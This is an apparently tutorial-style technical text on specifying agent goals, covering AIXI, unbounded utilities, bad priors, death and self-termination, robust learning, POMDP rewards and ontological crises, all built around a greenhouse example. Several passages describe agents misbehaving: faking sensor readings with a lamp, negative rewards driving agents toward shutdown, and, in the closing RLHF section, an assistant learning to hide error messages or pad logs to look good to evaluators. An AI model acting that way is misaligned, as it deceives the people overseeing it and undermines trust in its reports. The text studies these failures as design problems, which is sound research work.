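Here t is the number of steps already taken and m is the last step that counts. Each r is the reward in that step's percept. Σ(e) adds up the results for all possible percepts, and max(a) takes the result for the best action. The first operation, argmax, picks the action that leads to the largest total. Maximizing and summing alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action.

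The two-day greenhouse calculation followed this rule with two candidate environments instead of infinitely many. The agent chose the better action after each possible reading, averaged over the readings, and compared the results for heating today and waiting today. The formula uses the probability of the whole history, including the part that has already happened, so Bayes' rule is built into it. Dividing by the probability of the past would turn the totals into expected rewards, but it wouldn't change which action is best, because every action's total would be divided by the same number.

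No computer can carry out the rule exactly. AIXI serves as a definition of ideal behaviour, which practical agents can at best approximate.

The same paper examines a variant called joint AIXI, which treats actions as data to explain along with the percepts, so its weights depend on both. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if an adversary chose the actions, joint AIXI could fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next percept. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

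The version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter published in December 2025, with a general utility function in place of the sum of rewards, chooses the policy

π* = argmax(π) V(π, ξ), where V is the expected value of u(h)

The utility function u assigns a nonnegative number to every infinite history, and also to every finite one in case the interaction ends. It must be continuous, which rules out goals such as the one where pressing the button later is always better. A designer could directly give this agent the goal of getting three "warm" readings in a row.

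### Utilities without a limit

An average over infinitely many candidates may not exist. Suppose candidate n has weight 1/2ⁿ and would give the agent utility 2ⁿ. Each candidate then adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum grows without limit. A designer might hope to avoid this by choosing weights that shrink faster.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proved that faster-shrinking weights don't help if the mixture includes every computable environment. In the paper's setting, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input, and its utility depends on the output. Every computable function that fits the data so far has a positive weight, and some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each weight. If the utility function is computable and has no upper or lower limit,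 the expected utility of every untested input fails to converge.

The proof relies on the fact that short programs can produce enormous numbers. A 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹ in AIXI's mixture, but it can print a number with a billion digits. If utility equals the number printed, that one hypothesis contributes far more to the average than all the ordinary ones. De Blanc considers the largest output that any of the first n programs produces for the chosen input. For any function that a program can compute, this largest output exceeds the function's value for infinitely many n. This includes the function that limits how fast the weights shrink, so infinitely many hypotheses each contribute a term of at least 1 in absolute value to the sum.

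Experience doesn't solve the problem, because after any finite amount of data, some hypotheses that fit the data still predict enormous utilities later. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utility depends on the observations and is unbounded above in a way a program can confirm, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, whatever has happened so far. The agent then has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

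De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to use a bounded utility function, for which the average always exists. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻³⁰¹ can change a policy's value by at most 10⁻³⁰¹. A designer could also use fewer hypotheses, or a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example of the latter is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the observations, which has no upper limit but a finite average. He also suggests a utility that depends on something other than observations. He considers the assumption that utility depends only on observations perhaps the most questionable one in his paper, because such an agent resembles a person who cares only about their perception of their family.

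Requiring the utility to be bounded is a modest restriction in practice. The greenhouse utility is bounded because there are finitely many days and each reward is 0 or 1. Any discounted sum of bounded rewards is also bounded, as is any utility that meets Wyeth and Hutter's continuity requirement when there are finitely many actions and percepts. An undiscounted count of "warm" readings over an unlimited future is unbounded, so a gardener who cares equally about every warm reading has to set a final date or accept that distant readings count for less.

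### How much depends on the prior

The choice of prior can matter as much as the choice of goal. With one day left, an agent heats if it gives "strong" a weight of 0.5 and waits if it gives it a weight of 0.1, even with the same reward function and the same data. With the weights 2^−K(ν), the prior depends on the machine the programs are written for, because a description that is short on one machine may be long on another.

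For prediction alone, this choice makes little difference, because it changes the limit on the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee. Its first example, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each hypothesis includes a string of m binary digits and swaps the agent's two actions at the steps where the digit is 1. All 2ᵐ strings have equal weight. In a greenhouse with a strong heater and a control panel wired in this way, heating and waiting would each give a "warm" reading with probability (0.74 + 0.34)/2 = 0.54 every day. The agent could learn nothing from the readings about the next day's wiring, so every policy would be equally good.

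Their dogmatic prior is more troubling. The designer, or bad luck, picks any computable policy π. One hypothesis, ν, gives the same percepts as the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + ½εξ

where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent obeys, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so experience never changes their relative weights. The threat keeps a weight of 1/(1 + ε), and with values scaled from 0 to 1, disobedience is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent follows π unless the expected value of doing so under ξ falls to ε or below. At ε = 0.1, the weight on the threat is about 0.91 and disobedience is worth at most 0.09.

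Suppose the greenhouse agent knows that the heater is strong but suspects that using it even once would leave the thermometer stuck at "cold" forever. If the agent gives this suspicion a weight of w, heating every day is worth 0.74 × (1 − w) a day, compared with 0.34 for waiting. When w is above 0.54, the agent always waits. One "warm" reading after heating would refute the suspicion, but the agent never heats, and the readings it gets after waiting don't change w.

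Using priors of this kind, Leike and Hutter show that an agent can be optimal under its own prior and nearly as bad as possible under another. In one example, an agent predicting a sequence of binary digits gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. They also consider calling a policy optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In the class of all computable environments, every policy meets this standard, because for any rival policy there is an environment that rewards the first and punishes the rival. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a prior under which AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, takes no action.

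One reply is that nobody would choose such a prior, so researchers should look for a natural computer on which to base the weights. Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines look unnatural, but Markus Müller's attempt to define a natural one failed. Requiring the machine to be easy to translate to and from a standard one leaves open which standard machine to choose, and it may not exclude much. For the dogmatic prior, translation in one direction needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01.

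Another response is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to 0 in every computable environment. Leike and Hutter point out that this guarantee compares the agent only with the best it can still achieve from its current situation, so an agent stuck in an inescapable trap with low rewards can satisfy it. BayesExp also takes exploratory actions that it has calculated are very likely to be harmful or dangerous, so it is little improvement for a robot near people.

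Restricting the class of environments is more promising. If the agent observes the full state, can always recover from its mistakes, and has a horizon that keeps growing, the best policy for the mixture eventually does as well as an agent that knows the environment. Even without these restrictions, the agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. But its estimates for actions it never takes may stay wrong forever, as they do for the agent that always waits. Most designers would do well to write down a few realistic candidate environments and check how the best policy changes with their weights.

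### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture do not always predict a next percept. A program may run forever without producing output, and no general method can identify all such programs in advance, so the mixture has to include them. For instance, after a given action, a hypothesis might assign probability 0.5 to "warm" and 0.3 to "cold", leaving the remaining 0.2 unassigned.

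Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of death, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that for an agent maximizing expected reward, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter offer another interpretation, in which the missing probability reflects only ignorance, because the interaction will continue but the hypothesis does not predict how.

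Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, where an agent can risk ending the interaction for a larger reward, shows how much the interpretation of missing probability matters. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the probability is missing each time the agent takes it. If the missing probability is interpreted as death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, as calculated earlier, while always taking action 1 is worth 1.

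The missing probability can also be interpreted as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter consider all the ordinary probability distributions that complete the hypothesis by assigning the missing probability in any way. Under a cautious rule, a policy's value is the lowest expected utility among these distributions. In the perilous environment, rewards can only be 1 or 2, so the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step.

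An agent that always takes action 2 is thus sure of at least 1 at each step, which is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 in total. It gets an additional 1 at step t if the hypothesis has kept predicting up to and including that step, which has probability 1/2ᵗ. The discount weight is also 1/2ᵗ, so the extra rewards are worth

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

The total is 4/3, so always taking action 2 is now better than always taking action 1.

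A third option, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, is to rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The reward of 2 then becomes certain:

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, worst case, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
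| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The third row follows from the same definitions. If 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, which has the same effect as death. A designer could therefore reverse the ranking by adding 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if the environment never gives that reward.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability usually matches a real chance of death, and they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Under suitable conditions, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below, which is not possible for every utility function under the death interpretation. This technical advantage is a weak reason to prefer the worst-case value when the interpretations lead to different actions. If an agent can break down, the designer should include that possibility in the candidate environments and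 assign it a utility.

### When ending becomes attractive

Under the death interpretation, ending the interaction is worth 0, so subtracting a constant from every reward can change which action is best. Suppose the greenhouse agent has a strong heater, ten days left and a third action, cutting the power, which ends the interaction. Heating every day is worth 7.4 and cutting the power is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, a "warm" reading earns 0 and a "cold" one earns −1. Heating every day is then worth 7.4 − 10 = −2.6, while cutting the power is still worth 0 and becomes the best action.

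Martin and colleagues prove that, in any environment the agent knows, an agent whose rewards are all negative takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. If rewards are never negative and some other action has a positive value, the agent avoids certain death. Shifting the rewards can change how the agent ranks these actions because the reward after death stays at 0. An added constant can change the goal in a similar way when episodes differ in length, and the remedy is similar too. The designer can write the state after death into the environment explicitly and shift its reward along with the rest.

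Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards so that an agent capable enough to become dangerous would shut itself down. They concede that an agent seeking its own destruction is also dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a serious design problem.

Missing probability can also lead an agent to learn that a dangerous action is safe. Suppose an agent in the perilous environment starts by giving equal weight to the true hypothesis and to a safe one, where action 2 always gives 2 and nothing is missing. Each time the agent takes action 2 and survives, the weight of the true hypothesis halves relative to the safe one. After ten survivals, its weight is only 1/1,025, although the next attempt is as dangerous as the first. On average, one in 1,024 agents would survive that long in the perilous environment, and that agent would be almost certain that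 it had never been in danger. Dying would be evidence of the danger, but the agent cannot learn from its own death. An agent that never takes action 2 keeps its original weights and remains cautious.

### Worst-case rules over sets of environments

All the learning results above assume that the true environment, or a close equivalent, is among the candidates. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls this unrealistic for agents in the physical world, which is far more complex than anything they could compute. The assumption is especially doubtful when the environment contains other agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. The strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it, in which case at least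 one player faces an opponent it has ruled out. AIXI has this problem when it faces a copy of itself, because its mixture contains only environments that programs can at least approximate from below, and AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than that.

Appel and Kosoy use hypotheses that are deliberately incomplete. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over observations instead of a single distribution. The true distribution may be any member of the set, may change over time, and may depend on the agent's past behaviour. A household robot, for example, could use single distributions for the objects it moves and sets of distributions for the people around it. The value of an action under such a hypothesis is its worst-case expected reward.

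Suppose the mains voltage in the greenhouse varies in a way the agent cannot model. Heating then gives a "warm" reading with a probability between 0.50 and 0.74 if the heater is strong, and between 0.18 and 0.26 if it is weak. Waiting still gives one with probability 0.34. Heating is the better action with a strong heater, because its worst-case value is 0.50 a day compared with 0.34 for waiting, but waiting is better with a weak one.

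The agent still has to find out which heater it has. Appel and Kosoy measure its success by its regret:

regret = (number of days) × (best worst-case value under the true hypothesis) − (expected total reward)

Over 100 days, the agent's target is 50 "warm" readings if the heater is strong and 34 if it is weak. If the heater is strong and the voltage happens to stay high, heating every day yields 74 "warm" readings on average, well above the target. An agent with low regret under every hypothesis therefore also does reasonably well when the environment is harmless.

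How the designer represents what the agent doesn't know greatly affects its behavior. If one hypothesis included both the strong and weak heaters, heating would have a worst-case value of 0.18, and the agent would wait forever, even with a perfect heater. With a separate hypothesis for each, the agent can learn which heater it has and apply the worst case only to the voltage. A designer should therefore give the agent separate hypotheses for anything it can learn, and use sets only for what it cannot predict.

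A worst-case rule does not maximize expected utility. If one bet pays 1 when the heater is strong and another pays 1 when it is weak, an agent that knows nothing about the heater gives each a worst-case value of 0. Choosing between the bets with a fair coin toss pays 1 with probability 1/2 whichever heater it is, so the toss has a worst-case value of 0.5. The rule ranks the two bets equally but ranks the toss above both, which violates the independence axiom. Kosoy and Pathak note that the rule follows from a different set of natural axioms, so the designer has to decide which axioms suit the agent's situation. The same reward function can be used with either rule.

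An agent can learn under these rules in a useful range of cases. For problems where the possible average outcomes satisfy unknown linear equations, Appel and Kosoy prove that an agent can keep its regret growing only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds. Over 100 times as many rounds, total regret is then about 10 times as large, and regret per round is about a tenth as large. Their method may require an impractical amount of computation. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast method with the same regret rate for the special case where the actions and the outcomes each form a ball and the reward is a linear function of both.

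In a simpler, slower-learning version of Kosoy and Pathak's method, the agent repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes to reduce the noise. If the average contradicts its current estimate of what is possible, the agent enlarges the estimate. It then chooses the action with the best worst case under that estimate. It doesn't need to discover everything the environment could do, because possibilities that never occur cannot reduce its reward. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of their special case are NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that works for all instances.

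## Stating a goal about something the agent cannot observe

So far, the greenhouse agent has received its reward for "warm" readings. But the gardener wants a warm bed, and a reading is only evidence of one. The difference matters when the agent can change the readings without changing the bed. Suppose it has a third action, holding the thermometer to a lamp. If the agent does this, the thermometer always reads "warm", but the bed is warm with probability 0.3, the same as if the agent had waited.

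| Action | Chance of a "warm" reading | Chance of a warm bed |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| Lamp | 1 | 0.3 |

An agent that gets 1 for each "warm" reading will use the lamp every morning. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes the same failure more generally: an agent may prefer situations where a sensory error shows the maximum reward, even though the true reward is small. The designer could withhold the reward whenever the agent uses the lamp, but would then have to anticipate every similar trick. It is better to state the goal in terms of the bed, which requires a model of how the readings relate to the bed.

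### Hidden states and beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an environment with hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the hidden state changes from s to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). The designer also specifies a probability for each starting state. The designer can make the reward depend on the hidden state, even though the agent never sees that state.

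The agent keeps a belief, b, which gives the probability of each hidden state. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule turns it into a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over the old states s gives the probability of each new state s′, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

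After heating and a "warm" reading, the agent's belief that the bed is warm is 0.72/0.74 ≈ 0.973. This doesn't depend on yesterday's belief because heat does not carry over. The agent would need its old belief if an unheated bed stayed warm with probability 0.6 and a cold one became warm with probability 0.1. If it then waited the next morning, it would predict a warm bed with probability 0.973 × 0.6 + 0.027 × 0.1 ≈ 0.586, and a "cold" reading would lower that to 0.136. In the original greenhouse, waiting and reading "cold" gives 0.045 whatever the agent believed the day before.

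*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) restates the known result that the belief is a sufficient summary of the history, so an agent that knows the model can keep the belief and discard the history.

### Turning a goal about states into a goal about histories

The general framework assigns utilities to histories of actions and percepts, and a warm bed is neither. If the model is known, however, we can replace any utility for hidden states with a utility for histories that gives every policy the same value. Let s be the whole sequence of hidden states and U(s) its utility. The replacement is the average utility of the hidden states, given what the agent has done and observed:

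u(h) = E[U(s) | h] = Σ P(s | h) × U(s)

For the proof, write the joint probability of the hidden states and the history as

P(s, h | π) = A(h) × M(s, h)

Here A(h) is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action, and M(s, h) is the product of the model's probabilities for each state and observation. The policy terms depend only on the history, because that is all the agent sees. They therefore cancel when we calculate the probability of the hidden states:

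P(s | h) = A(h)M(s, h) / Σ A(h)M(s′, h) = M(s, h) / Σ M(s′, h)

The sum in the denominator runs over all state sequences s′. Thus u(h) is the same function whichever policy the agent follows. Its expected value is

Σ P(h | π) u(h) = ΣΣ P(h | π) P(s | h) U(s) = ΣΣ P(s, h | π) U(s)

The last expression is the expected utility of the hidden states, so the two values are equal. The cancellation fails if the actions depend on something outside the history. For example, if a gardener feels the soil before deciding whether to heat, the action is itself evidence about the bed.

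In the greenhouse, the replacement pays the probability that the bed is warm after each combination of action and reading:

| Action and reading | Chance of the reading | Converted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, "warm" | 0.74 | 0.973 |
| Heat, "cold" | 0.26 | 0.308 |
| Wait, "warm" | 0.34 | 0.794 |
| Wait, "cold" | 0.66 | 0.045 |
| Lamp, "warm" | 1 | 0.3 |

Heating is worth 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.8, waiting is worth 0.34 × 0.794 + 0.66 × 0.045 = 0.3, and using the lamp is worth 0.3. Each value is the probability that the bed is warm, so the lamp no longer helps. A "warm" reading after using the lamp is worth less than a "cold" reading after heating, because the lamp reading provides no evidence about the bed.

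The designer has to convert the utility itself, which may give a different result from converting the facts it depends on. Suppose a gardener values the square of the number of warm mornings, and the agent heats twice but reads "cold" both times. The expected number of warm mornings is 0.615, and its square is 0.379. The expected square is 0.805, more than twice as much, and using it as the reward preserves the value of each policy.

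### Rewards for knowing

The converted reward is linear in the belief, meaning that it is the average of the rewards for each state, weighted by the probability of that state. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, 2010) considers goals whose rewards are not linear in the belief because they concern the agent's knowledge. In surveillance, for example, the goal may be to know where a hidden object is. An agent can achieve this without ever seeing the object, by searching every location but one. A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express this goal, because the object was in the same place before the agent knew where it was.

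They therefore let the reward be any function of the belief and the action. One choice is negative entropy, which measures how far the belief is from complete uncertainty. For a bed that is warm with probability b, it is

ρ(b) = 1 + b log₂ b + (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

This is 0 at b = 0.5 and 1 when the agent is certain. Its average over the readings is 0.64 for heating, 0.57 for waiting and 0.12 for the lamp. The thermometer provides more information after waiting than after heating (0.46 bits compared with 0.36), but heating leaves the agent more certain because the bed was already more predictable before the reading. A designer who wants the agent to learn as much as possible should reward the reduction in entropy instead.

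The designer can also ask the agent for its best guess about the bed and give a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Heating and waiting then tie at 0.90, because in both cases the agent should trust the thermometer. The lamp is worth 0.70. Araya-López and colleagues acknowledge the argument that information is always a means to some end, so a well-defined problem never needs a reward for knowledge. They reply that in practice designers sometimes separate the task of finding information from the task of using it, as when a robot explores an area before anyone knows what it will find there.

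Negative entropy is convex, so the average reward over several beliefs is at least as high as the reward for their average. After heating but before looking at the thermometer, the agent's belief is 0.8, which gives a reward of 0.28. After the reading, the average reward is 0.64. A linear reward would average 0.8 both before and after the reading, so the reading would have no value unless it improved a later decision. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is convex, the value function is too. Existing planning methods can then approximate the reward with linear pieces and keep the error within known limits.

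Later work has extended these methods. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) adapts tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs, to belief-dependent rewards. The reward in *Resolving Multiple-Dynamic Model Uncertainty in Hypothesis-Driven Belief-MDPs* (2024) balances finding the correct hypothesis against performing well on the underlying task, so the designer must decide how much weight to give each.

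### The model behind the rewards

The converted rewards are correct only for the model that produced them. Suppose the heater is in fact the weak one, which makes the bed warm with probability 0.2. Heating now gives a "warm" reading 26% of the time, and the same table credits it with

0.26 × 0.973 + 0.74 × 0.308 ≈ 0.481

Heating is actually worth 0.2, less than the 0.3 for waiting. An agent that learned the new frequencies perfectly would still heat every morning, because the error is in the reward function. Each time it read "cold" after heating, it would receive a reward of 0.308, even though the bed was almost certainly cold. With the correct model, the reward would be 0.027.

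The designer can avoid this error by including the heater's strength in the hidden state. If both strengths are equally likely at first, the agent receives 0.90 for heating on the first morning if the reading is "warm" and 0.10 if it is "cold". After two "cold" readings, it would receive only 0.77 for a "warm" one, because the heater is probably weak. The same action and reading can now produce different rewards on different days, so the converted reward is no longer Markov. Later readings also change the estimate for earlier mornings. If the agent heats twice and reads "warm" both times, the probability that the bed was warm on the first morning rises from 0.90 to 0.94. The designer can give the reward for each morning immediately or wait until the end, since both methods give the same expected total.

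The proof still holds with this larger model, but only under the designer's prior and only if the true heater is among the candidates. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) drop the prior in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. They score each policy by its lowest expected reward across a finite set of models. If that set contains one strong and one weak heater, the agent waits forever, as it did when a single worst-case hypothesis included both.

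Uncertainty about the sensors alone can make planning much harder. An agent that sees the exact state can find the best policy quickly, even in a fairly large problem. Bovy and colleagues show that when several models differ in which observation stands for which state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems that hard. POMDPs over a fixed number of steps are already that hard in general.

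### Goals that no reading can settle

Sometimes the agent can never find out which model is correct. Suppose the thermometer's labels may be swapped, so that it is wrong 90% of the time, in a greenhouse where heating makes the bed warm with probability 0.2 and waiting makes it warm with probability 0.7. The chances of a "warm" reading are then

Heat: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74

Wait: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

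These are the same as in the original greenhouse, and the lamp reads "warm" in both, so the agent can never learn from experience which one it is in. Yet it should heat in the original and wait in the other. If it gives the original model a weight of w, heating is worth 0.2 + 0.6w and waiting is worth 0.7 − 0.4w. Because the readings never change w, the agent heats every morning if w is above one half and never heats if w is below.

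*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simpler example. One of two actions leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with a reward of 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and always receives the same observation. Kosoy also shows that converting the goal into a reward over observations hides the difficulty, because the conversion preserves each policy's expected utility but not its Bayesian regret. Bayesian regret is the policy's average shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true environment from the start.

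Suppose w is 0.5 in the greenhouse with possibly swapped labels. Every morning is then worth 0.5, whether the agent heats or waits. An agent that knew the truth would get 0.8 or 0.7, an average of 0.75, so the regret is 0.25 a day. If the designer first converts the goal into a reward function over observations, that function contains the 50–50 doubt about the labels. Even an agent that knows everything else then gets 0.5, so the regret appears to be 0. Someone who evaluated the agent with the converted reward would conclude that it had nothing left to learn.

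Kosoy's solution rewards only differences that could in principle affect an observation. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations for every way the agent might act. Two hidden states that give the same probabilities are the same instrumental state and must earn the same reward. The gardener's goal fails this test as it stands. Heat does not carry over, so once the agent has its reading, the condition of the bed that morning makes no difference to anything it will observe later.

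A strip of paper in the soil that turns red if the bed is warm would solve the problem, provided the agent can dig it up the next morning instead of heating. The reward for a morning can then be the probability that the strip would be red if the agent dug it up. A few checks would show whether the thermometer's labels are swapped. After that, the agent could rely on the readings without digging.

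The reward must also be continuous, so that observations in the distant future matter very little. And it must be affine: the reward of a mixture of two instrumental states must be the weighted average of their rewards. Expected utility requires this because the agent can't distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states. Kosoy proves that these conditions hold exactly when the reward has an unbiased estimate from some experiment that ends with probability 1 and whose possible results lie within fixed limits.

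The score for a single experiment may fall outside the range of the reward. If the strip shows the wrong colour 10% of the time, the experiment can score 1.125 for red and −0.125 for no change. A warm bed then scores 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 on average, and a cold one scores 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

The experiment may also destroy what it measures. In Kosoy's illustration, an agent uses levers to bend scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. To have any paperclips, the agent must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from earlier looks.

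Kosoy derives an upper limit on regret for a case where the agent sees every state but does not know what the states mean. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which balls are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier, so it has to weigh a few. If none of the robot's actions are irreversible and its experiments are short on average, its regret per step approaches 0 as it becomes more farsighted. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the limit shrinks with the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when the agent perceives its rewards. Making the agent 1,000 times more farsighted reduces the limit by a factor of about 10 instead of 32.

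The method does not handle goals that require the agent's own destruction. A bodyguard robot may need to block a bullet that destroys it, after which it receives no observations that depend on whether the person survived. All outcomes after its destruction are therefore the same instrumental state and have the same reward. Kosoy suggests that a human adviser could supply the missing values, but leaves the details for later work.

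Other researchers keep an ordinary reward for each step and study what happens when the agent cannot always see it. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024), the agent may have to ask a person for supervision or switch on a monitoring system to find out its reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for such agents to explore. The gardener's noon score would fit this setting if the gardener visited only on some days.

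### When the model's terms change

A designer who defines a goal by a model's hidden states has a further problem if the agent replaces the model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an agent's model of its environment its ontology. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its utility function no longer applies to anything.

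Goals about percepts avoid this crisis because the possible percepts stay the same. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. The converted utility u(h) has a similar weakness. After the agent changes its model, u(h) still gives a number for every history, but those numbers come from the old model, as with the weak heater. The designer should therefore keep the original goal and translate it into the new model.

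De Blanc proposes a map, φ, from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map may be uncertain, so it gives each new state a set of probabilities over old states. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, a program also constructs a map from old states to new ones. It adjusts both maps, without using the names of the states, until each model, with its states translated, predicts the other's observations and the effects of each action as accurately as possible.

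He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs matched the two ends, and the positions next to them, with their old counterparts. It matched the new middle position with each of the two old inner positions with probability about one half. The right end therefore kept a utility of 1 and every other position had 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been to stand one step from the right end, the new fourth position would have had a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

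De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much calculation for large models. A more basic problem is that predictions may not capture what the designer cares about. Suppose the greenhouse agent discovers that the bed can be warm near the heater, where the thermometer is, and cold at the far end. The readings would be mostly "warm", so the map would treat this state as a warm bed, though half the seeds are cold. The old model did not distinguish the two halves, so only the gardener can say how much a half-warm bed is worth.

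Kosoy avoids translating a goal between models by defining rewards through observations, which every model predicts. A designer would probably still start with a goal stated in one model and have to extend it to the others. Kosoy suggests choosing the extension with the shortest program. Kosoy also doubts that de Blanc's maps always produce a valid instrumental reward.

### Evaluators who see only part of the outcome

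When a person supplies the reward, what that person can observe matters as well as what the agent can observe. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models. People compare examples of the system's behaviour, a program infers a return function from their choices, and the system learns to maximize that function. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what the system did.

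Their evaluator forms a belief about the hidden states and compares expected returns under that belief. If G_obs is the return the evaluator expects, the probability of preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + exp(−β[G_obs(A) − G_obs(B)]))

where β measures how consistently the evaluator chooses. At β = 1, for example, someone who prefers A 73% of the time judges it better by 1. Enough comparisons reveal all the differences, so if each state always produces the same observation, ordinary RLHF learns G_obs up to a constant. It then trains the system to look good to the evaluator.

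Suppose the gardener sees the readings but not the agent's actions, and believes the bed is warm with probability 0.9 after a "warm" reading and 0.1 after a "cold" one. Heating then appears to be worth 0.692 and the lamp 0.9, although their true values are 0.8 and 0.3. To separate the errors, Lang and colleagues compare the apparent and true returns for each sequence of hidden states, and average the overestimates and underestimates:

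apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

Heating: 0.8 + 0.036 − 0.144 = 0.692

Lamp: 0.3 + 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.9

Their main theorem follows from this equation. A policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. They call a larger overestimate that makes the policy look better "deceptive inflation". "Overjustification" means reducing the underestimate at the expense of true value, and the lamp does this as well as deceptive inflation.

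In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, and training teaches it to hide them if the evaluator is not suspicious enough when no message appears. In another, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so an evaluator who is too suspicious assumes that the assistant skipped the installation. The assistant then learns to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. Making evaluators more suspicious can therefore replace the first problem with the second.

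An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the true environment would estimate every policy's value correctly, but Lang and colleagues consider such an evaluator unrealistic. The scores would also no longer be a fixed function of the log, because a "warm" reading would be worth 0.973 from an agent that always heats and 0.3 from one that always uses the lamp. Showing the gardener the actions solves this problem, since the earlier conversion then applies.

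A designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can take them into account when inferring the return function, but several return functions may still fit the feedback. Suppose that after a certain log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant did or did not hide errors, and no other log distinguishes the two. The designer can then learn only the average of their values. An average of 5 could mean 5 for each, or 10 for hiding errors and 0 for not hiding them. Lang and colleagues call such differences between possible return functions the ambiguity, and show that it can lead to very bad policies even with unlimited data. If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

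Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four versions of the installation examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous in that version too.

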